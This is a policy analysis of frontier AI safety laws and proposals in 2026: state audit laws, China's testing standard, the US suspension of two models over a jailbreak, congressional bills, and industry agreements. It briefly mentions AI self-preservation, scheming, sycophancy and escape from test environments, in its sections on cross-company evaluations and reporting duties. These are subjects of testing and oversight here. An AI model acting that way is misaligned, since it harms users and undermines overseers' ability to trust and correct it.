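In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York had given up on such a requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts SB 315 with earlier laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves. The audits and the duty to have a framework both start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

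The Illinois act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). People harmed by a model can't sue under the act. They can't sue under the California and New York laws either (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

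The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly means following its own framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes it as an audit of compliance. If the framework calls for weak tests, a developer that runs them can still get a clean report. The audit would help most against a developer that promised good tests and then secretly skipped them. Catching this would give the developer's rivals some of the assurance they need to keep testing.

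Yearly audits are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with two other models in between. An auditor who arrived the following summer might find that the company had skipped a test in September, but by then customers would have moved on to newer models. The audit could deter a developer from skipping tests only if the developer feared the fine or the bad publicity.

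The three state laws are similar enough for developers to follow a single set of procedures. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in these states as well as everywhere else. It applies to all the leading American competitors, as a minimum standard must, but it mostly standardizes paperwork. Congress could also override it with a federal law.

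#### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors of AI companies. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to decide by January 1, 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations." They will have to show that they can assess an AI system's risks and are independent of the company they assess. The company may pay them at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

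The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that an audit is not a condition of developing or deploying a model. The main incentive to get one comes from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can use the audit in its defense, but the law doesn't provide a complete safe harbor, because the court may still decide that the developer should have tested more.

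AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on nobody may sell a covered audit without registering. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Without that waiting period, an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient.

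Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step toward future audit requirements. That seems right. Illinois requires audits although no one has settled what makes a good auditor, while California is setting standards for auditors without requiring audits. A state that did both could check that companies keep their promises, but it would still need to decide which tests they must promise to run.

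### China's pass mark

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require providers of public generative AI services to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service can shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this happens before the service launches, so the authorities can keep it off the market. They can also order a provider to correct violations, or suspend its service in serious cases.

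A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and sets out what the assessment should look like. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, gives the standard's exact figures. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. But its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a company that ignores it risks trouble with its filing.

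The standard lists 31 risks. Seventeen concern political and social content, such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, pornography and discrimination. The others are commercial violations, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to test for these risks, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and social risks and at least 20 for each of the others. It has people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random. It also checks the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions using technical means such as keyword searches and classification models. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

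Two further tests measure how often the model refuses to answer. The company asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

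The 90 percent mark is in the main text of the standard, but the question counts and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference," so companies probably have more freedom to depart from them. Under the standard, companies should also repeat the assessment after important updates, which makes it harder to avoid testing by calling a new model an update.

#### What the standard leaves out

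None of the 31 risks is about weapons, cyberattacks or a model's escape from human control. Some answers about weapons might fall under headings such as terrorism or national security, but those headings concern harmful content. The standard doesn't call for any dangerous-capability evaluations.

The pass mark would also be far too low for such risks, because it allows up to 100 out of 1,000 answers to contain one of the listed risks. That rate might be tolerable for mildly offensive jokes, but a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

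Averaging across risks makes this worse. Suppose a company has 2,000 questions, of which 50 concern one risk. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. The model could fail all of them and still score about 97.5 percent. A standard for catastrophic risks would need a separate pass mark for each risk.

The company also writes its own questions, so it can choose easy ones. If it trained the model on the same questions, a high score would mainly show that the model had learned those questions. The standard calls for monthly updates to the question bank, which should help, but a company that wants to pass has little reason to make the new questions harder.

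Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud are among the organizations listed as drafting the standard. Their engineers know how models fail, but the companies also have to pass the test, so they could favor an easy one. They could also favor a hard test that keeps out smaller competitors, as Leland warned professions might.

CSET questions how far China can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in its AI industry. Its doubt is reasonable, though CSET doesn't cite a case in which a company released a model that had failed. The standard also covers only services for the public, so a Chinese developer could use a powerful model internally for months without meeting any of these requirements.

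China's standard nevertheless shows that a government can specify a number of questions, a sampling method and a pass mark for general-purpose models, and that companies can keep releasing models under such rules. Catastrophic risks are harder to measure because testers have to find out what skilled users could do with a model, and they can't learn this by checking its answers for forbidden content.

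### The US federal executive

In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to let the government review their models, and within weeks it forced one developer to restrict two models it had already released. The administration based neither step on a public testing standard.

Reports in April that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself prompted the Trump administration to act. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a process by which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe." That process would have required models to pass safety tests, but compliance with the order President Trump signed in early June was voluntary.

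Its main provisions, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, ask developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners." They also direct the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency to develop classified benchmarks for assessing the models. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

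Classified benchmarks have one advantage over China's published method: developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But outsiders can't judge the quality of the tests, and developers don't know in advance what they have to achieve. A voluntary review also leaves cautious developers at a competitive disadvantage. If Company A waits 30 days for the government's results and Company B doesn't submit its model, B can launch a month earlier without breaking any rule.

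#### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, but Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing them.

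The controls formally barred only foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. A company that could check nationality might have kept serving Americans, even though an American could use the same jailbreak. Export controls are therefore a poor substitute for a power to block unsafe models.

The government had no published test that Anthropic could pass to end the suspension. White House officials initially wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On June 26, after two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had blocked the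 particular jailbreak, which was much less than officials had first demanded.

Lau and colleagues quote Dean Ball, who drafted much of the administration's AI policy in 2025 and was about to join OpenAI. He complained that the rules for getting a model approved kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself." The episode supports his complaint. If a developer doesn't know which tests will satisfy the government, more testing gives it little protection against a suspension, so the threat of one encourages testing less than a clear standard would.

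The suspension also affected only Anthropic. For 18 days, customers who relied on the company's two models had a reason to try its competitors. A minimum testing standard would have held those competitors to the same requirements on jailbreaks. Anthropic later began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could help regulators treat companies alike.

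In the government's defense, it acted quickly on a possible danger while Congress had passed nothing. That speed is an advantage, since the European Commission would probably need longer to force a withdrawal. But the warning came from the head of another company, not from a government test. If officials depend on such warnings, a company's rivals can decide which of its problems officials hear about.

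#### What followed

Near the end of June, OpenAI agreed to a White House request to release its GPT-5.6 models at first only to a small group of companies and organizations that the White House had vetted. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a leaked memo that this was not the company's preferred method and that he hoped for a more "sustainable" approach. OpenAI's consent may not have been entirely voluntary, since it had just seen the government impose controls on a company that refused a request.

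The Commerce Department also told Anthropic that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision. The government can therefore still influence releases through informal pressure, but nobody outside the talks can tell what it asks for or whether it asks the same of every developer.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is more open but weaker. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so a company that skipped an audit would risk criticism but not a fine. It also sets no common tests for auditors to check.

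### Which of these rules is a floor?

Suppose Company B decides to spend a single day testing its next model for biological and cyber risks. That is legal in California if B's framework allows it and B reports its results honestly, and the same will be true in New York. In Illinois, an auditor would confirm that B had followed its one-day plan. The June order and the White House Accord would not stop B either.

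In the European Union, B would be taking a legal risk. The Commission could argue that a single day of testing falls short of the state of the art, fine B and demand that it withdraw the model. The EU therefore has a minimum standard for catastrophic risks, but nobody can say exactly how much testing is enough until the Commission or a court decides, so Company A can't be confident that B will have to match its six months.

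China has a floor in the strict sense, because AI services offered to the public are supposed to reach a fixed minimum score before they launch. B would fail if its model produced too much forbidden content, but it could still spend only one day testing for biological and cyber risks, since the standard doesn't require any testing for them.

The size of the fines also affects whether developers take these rules seriously. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, which takes in $500 million a year. The $3 million maximum in New York and Illinois is a little over two days' revenue for the same company, and the EU's 3 percent is about 11 days' revenue for any company large enough for the percentage to apply. The state fines would matter even less to larger American developers, unless the attorney general counted many separate violations.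 If skipping a month of tests brings a month of extra sales of a successful model, only the European fine comes close to the gain, and the Commission's power to order a withdrawal is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

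## What would the mandates before the US Congress add?

Between them, the main bills and drafts before Congress would add three things that the state laws lack: government access to models before release, an outside judgment of whether a developer's safety plan is good enough, and a legal power to stop a dangerous model. None would make developers test for a set time or reach a set score. Congress had not passed any of them by early December 2026, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will expire.

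| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a model | Who orders the stop | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | The Energy Department | Failure to submit it for testing | The law itself bars release | Ordinary courts |
| Warner bill (July 2026) | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Nothing, though late access brings fines | Nobody | Ordinary courts, for the fines |
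| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The developer and, for the largest companies, licensed outsiders | An imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | The Commerce Department, then a federal court |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Still in dispute | A judgment that the model is unsafe | The federal government | A federal court |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | The developer and registered outsiders | An imminent risk from a short list | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The judge rules before any stop |

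### Testing by the government

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. According to a summary on Congress Docket, the program is meant to give Congress data and lessons for later oversight, which fits a program that studies models better than one that passes or fails them.

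Under this bill, Company B could not gain time by skipping the government's tests. But if the department could test only one model at a time, the order of its waiting list would determine who launched first, and a careful company might lose months through bad luck.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a lighter version on July 21, 2026. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The access includes the model's weights, so the agency could run the model itself. Companies that operate critical infrastructure could also test how the model affects their systems, which might let a power company fix a flaw before attackers use the model to find it.

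The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes this as a "mandatory secure testing environment," but only the access is mandatory. The NSA would send the developer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the bill doesn't require government approval or fixes. Company B could learn from the NSA that its model was good at attacking power grids and still release it on the 21st day.

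The 21-day wait would help Company A a little, because it would apply to every developer and A could use the time for its own tests without falling behind. If A wanted to test for six months, it would still fall behind during the remaining time.

The fines would be at least $100,000 a day, or about 7 percent of daily revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. A company could therefore launch early, withdraw the model within the seven days and pay no fine, though it might lose its customers' trust.

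Warner's bill covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk. It has no computing threshold, so it avoids covering harmless models just because they are large. A new board would work out how to measure performance at these tasks, and a developer could contest the need to register its model. Until the board has finished, however, a developer could plausibly claim that the rule did not apply to it.

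### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released in June.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, over the past 36 months, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it had done so, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization."

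The FRONTIER Act's main advance on the state laws is that the verifier would judge whether the framework was adequate. If Company B planned to test for a single day and did so, an Illinois auditor would confirm that it had followed its plan, but a competent verifier under the Act would report that the plan was too weak. The verifier would report to B and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and B would have to publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days.

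A framework is adequate if it keeps a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. As in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a model that speeds up medical research may justify more risk than one that writes advertisements. But rivals could face different standards, and a company could make up for weak safeguards with optimistic claims about benefits.

An unfavorable report would not stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven to comment. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file reports, but none for a plan that the verifier considers inadequate.

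The regulations could set a minimum testing standard instead. The bill gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and for verifiers' assessments. These could include a list of tests or a minimum number of days of testing, or they could be so general that every existing plan would meet them.

The size test leaves a gap because a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A company that spent $20 billion on models for its own research and sold almost nothing would not count even as "large," although it could be the leader's closest rival. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, avoids this gap. According to Baker Botts, it would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above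 $1 billion.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote on a combined AI package was possible in December.

In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people. The disclosure and audits would address the part of the race that happens inside companies, where a rule on public releases has no effect.

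### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

The Senate negotiators in September were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan describes a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, relaying a Reuters report based on two aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model.

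A duty of care could make a company liable for skipping a cheap and obvious test, even if its model posed no immediate danger. Its effect would depend on who could sue and for how much, and the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. They still disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

Anthropic's draft would leave testing to developers and outside evaluators, and it would protect whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

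The draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from seeking to suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a clause, since the government forced two of its models offline in June. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act would prevent any official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the act's own procedure. An official who cited a lesser danger might still be able to use export controls.

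### When an evaluator finds a dangerous model

Suppose an evaluator finishes testing a model ten days before its planned release and finds that it could give attackers serious help in shutting down part of the power grid. Nobody can get that help elsewhere, and a single attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage. The evaluator considers the risk imminent.

Reports of the changes to the FRONTIER Act do not mention its emergency procedure, so the July text is the best guide to how that procedure would work in Trahan's version.

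| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act with Trahan's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the evaluator must tell | The Commerce Department | The commerce secretary; state attorneys general can sign up for copies |
| How fast | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment | As soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of finding the risk |
| Who can stop the release | A federal judge in Washington | The commerce secretary |
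| What happens if nobody acts | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead |
| When a court can decide | Before the stop | After a final order, up to 45 days into the stop |

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have at least seven days left to persuade a judge. If it took two weeks to prepare its case, the model would already have been released. A later order would achieve little if anyone could download the model's weights, because people would have kept copies.

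Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop the release on the day the warning arrived, without notice if the danger was too urgent. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 more. This provisional order would last at most 45 days. The secretary could then issue a renewable 90-day final order, which the company could challenge in court. Defying an order would bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, more than twice the daily revenue of the smallest "very large" developer. Anyone who defied an order willfully could also face prison.

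The FRONTIER Act is the better design for a fast-moving danger, but it would let the secretary, a political appointee, take a company's product off the market for weeks before a court could intervene on anything but constitutional grounds. The bill limits this power by requiring an order to describe the danger, any fix that would remove it, and the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic had no such protection in June, when officials' demands changed during the talks.

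Both procedures apply only if the evaluator considers the risk imminent. A company could argue that an unreleased model threatens nobody yet. But the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as "present or impending," which arguably covers the risk from a model due for release in ten days.

If the evaluator decided the danger was serious but not imminent, the 72-hour deadline would not apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have seven days to report a new finding that overturned an earlier favorable report. The company would then have seven days to respond, and the verifier would have seven more to comment. By the end of that process, the model could have been on sale for eleven days.

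### A floor or an emergency brake?

A power to stop models that threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property is an emergency measure. It does little to make developers test, because officials can use it only after somebody has found the danger. Company B finds fewer dangers in one day of testing than Company A does in six months, so B's own testing is less likely to lead officials to stop its model. Independent evaluators reduce this advantage only if they run their own tests instead of mostly reviewing B's.

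The brake could cost a careless company sales. Suppose skipping a month of tests raises the chance of a 90-day suspension by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is 4.5 days of sales, which is small compared with a month's head start. The deterrent would be much stronger if the government were likely to catch the danger and keep renewing its order.

The threshold also leaves out large harms that are spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model for 40 cyberattacks that each did $50 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the FRONTIER Act's limit. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies recently disclosed caused deaths or damage on that scale. This suggests that officials would rarely use the power, though it doesn't show that the threshold is too high, because the threshold concerns what a model could do.

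There is a good argument for keeping the threshold high. Stopping a model can cut off millions of users, and officials with a lower threshold might stop models for trivial or political reasons. But aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can also ground it later. It would be a mistake to treat the power to stop a model as a substitute for requiring it to meet a minimum standard before release.

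Reporting duties can use a much lower threshold than suspensions, because a report burdens a company less. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, argues that a developer would have 72 hours to report a model's escape from its test environment, even if the model did no damage. A separate bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such reports could show regulators which tests to require later.

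Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed rules closer to aircraft certification. Under her National AI Charter Act, companies would have to demonstrate in government facilities that high-risk systems are safe before releasing them. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need approval from Congress to operate, and no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the act as a framework rather than an introduced bill. The testing requirement would be more likely to pass without the other provisions.

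### Should states be able to go further?

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Suppose Congress required 30 days of testing and California required 60. If the federal rule was only a minimum, developers that sold models in California would have to test for 60 days. If it preempted state law, 30 days would be enough everywhere.

Either rule would treat the leading American developers alike, because they all sell in California. Congress therefore doesn't need to override stricter states to stop a race. The choice between the rules has more effect on how high the standard is and who can raise it if Congress is slow to act.

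The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." The word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws would survive. A state might also be able to order developers to run 60 days of their own tests, since that is not obviously disclosure, auditing or reporting. The June draft would probably have blocked such a law, because for three years it would have overridden state rules on how companies build models.

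Supporters want one set of rules instead of fifty. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Conflicting test methods would waste effort without making anyone safer, but so far the three state laws are similar enough to avoid this. *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, adds that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal standard, so enforcement would not depend on the federal government alone. This would guard against a lax administration, but a state could enforce only the standard that Washington had set.

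In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July text won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that supports audits of AI developers, welcomed its narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

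The order in which the rules take effect is another problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for a federal framework, warns against displacing state laws before test methods and certified assessors exist. The FRONTIER Act is open to the same criticism because its limits on state law would apply at once, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with capacity. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, that requirement would begin no sooner than about 18 months after the bill became law.

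Trahan's November version would override only state laws that are less strict, so the federal standard would become a minimum. Courts would still have to decide what "less strict" means. A state law might be stricter than the federal one on incident reports, requiring them within 24 hours, but weaker on audits, requiring none. Congress could reduce such disputes by specifying that each duty be compared separately.

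Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The company wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law." Its position is consistent only if its own draft is strong. Because the draft lets developers decide how much testing to do, it does not look strong enough to justify replacing state powers to require more testing.

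### Delay, cost and who writes the rules

Opponents of mandates worry about delay. Warner's 21-day wait would use up about a sixth of the four-month lead that Mozilla estimated for the best closed American models. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft impose no routine wait, so they would delay few releases, but they also do less to protect a company that wants to take its time. A common wait applies to every American rival, so apart from its effect on foreign competition, it would mainly hurt users, who would get useful models later.

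Cost could be a more serious objection for small companies. Suppose, for illustration, that an outside assessment costs $10 million a year. That would be about 0.3 percent of annual AI spending for a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, and 3 percent for one that spends $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that their thresholds spare smaller innovators, and the full assessments do apply only to the largest companies. The fines are less well matched to company size. At the maximum of $1 million a day, a company with $50 million in revenue over three years could lose a year's revenue in 17 days.

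Lawfare published a more general warning that early AI rules can entrench the companies best able to comply. Warner's risk board would include experts from AI developers, but members would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that directly benefited them or their employers. Without those experts, the board would know less about how the models work.

The bills so far give incumbents more opportunity to keep the rules weak than to keep competitors out. Small companies are mostly exempt, but large ones can lobby for vague minimum requirements, hire lenient verifiers and dispute whether a risk is imminent. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, and would require a yearly federal study of verifiers' independence. But it would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits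 over catastrophic harm, which would remove one reason for them to be strict.

The government may also lack the people and methods to do the testing well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary without Senate confirmation. The bill does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. An official who had to hire staff, write three sets of rules in 180 days and license an industry that barely exists would probably start with modest requirements.

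Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, sees an advantage in private verifiers because they can improve their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law. That addresses the concern that legislation would lock in a poor test. But the government still needs people who can tell a good verifier from a bad one, and it would be safer to build that expertise before relying on the verifiers.

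### The White House and the next Congress

President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the AI industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). CNA reports that he dismissed calls to slow the technology as "negative forces."

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January. They will control the committees and choose which bills get hearings. Thune will no longer lead the majority and Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship, so the Senate draft may have to start again under Democrats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major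 factor" in their vote for Congress. That figure combines worries about AI safety with anger about data centers, so it is weak evidence that voters want testing rules.

Democrats still need Republican votes to pass most bills. Getting past a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every seat is filled and every member votes. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

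Some Republicans already support mandates, including Hawley and three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors. But Trahan's changes may drive away Obernolte, her most important Republican partner. A bill that let states set stricter rules would be a better floor, but it might be harder to pass over a veto.

Preempting state AI laws without setting a federal standard also has little support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Democrats have now won full control of six more state governments, Lau and colleagues report. If some of those states pass stricter testing laws, AI companies will have a stronger reason to press for a federal law to override those laws, and Democrats in Congress will be able to demand more testing in return.

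## Can developers set a floor by agreement?

Developers can agree to test without action by Congress. They have a reason to do so, because in the earlier example of a market worth 100, both companies earn more when both test than when neither does. But a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs, so each company still does better by breaking it. An agreement works as a floor only if it lets the companies see who is testing and makes cheating expensive.

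### When rivals can trust one another

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat safety as a collective action problem. Everyone would gain from cooperating, but each expects to gain more by not doing so. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, though the companies can still compete over everything else.

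They name five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

- The companies trust one another.
- All of them gain a lot if all cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and a rival doesn't.
- A company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A well-designed agreement can improve some of these conditions. If Company A promises six months of testing and then learns that Company B stopped after three, A has lost a great deal. If both first promise only ten extra days, A risks much less and learns whether B keeps its word.

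Other conditions have changed since 2019. The losses developers share from carelessness now look larger, because accidents at a few companies have turned the public against the whole industry. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails. The gain from cheating has probably grown too, now that the leading companies are worth around a trillion dollars.

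Askell and colleagues concede that their argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which may not exist. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If coming second is only a small disadvantage, developers can easily keep an agreement on testing, but they also need it less.

### Separate policies, shared tests and public pledges

In the loosest arrangement, each company writes its own safety policy and shares it with the others. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies look similar because both tie precautions to what a model can do. But either company can change its policy without the other's consent, and both have changed theirs.

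The Frontier Model Forum goes a little further. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members exchange information about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, and the Forum publishes guidance on how to test models. Shared methods make it harder for a company to pass off an easy test as a hard one. But the Forum has no power to make a member run a test or hold back a model.

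#### Testing each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI tried something more demanding in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results in August. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the testers looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety testing. Both companies relaxed some safeguards on their models that would have interfered with the tests.

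Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models, or better. It saw some worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at prioritizing the right instructions and recognizing their own uncertainty, but weaker at resisting jailbreaks. In tests for scheming, Claude did especially well or especially badly depending on the test. Models from both companies showed some sycophancy.

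The exercise showed that two close rivals could examine each other's products and publish unflattering findings. A rival makes a good examiner in some ways, since it has the expertise and no reason to be lenient. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to delay a launch. By the time the results came out, both had released newer models.

Repeating the exercise before release would be much harder. A company that tested its rival's unreleased model would learn how far ahead or behind it was, and in the race model of Armstrong and his coauthors, this knowledge tends to make racers less careful. An outside evaluator can run the same tests without telling either company how it compares with the other.

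#### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

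METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one, a poor record for a promise to publish a document. Most of the leading American developers, whose conduct matters most for a race, kept the promise, but they may have wanted to publish frameworks anyway.

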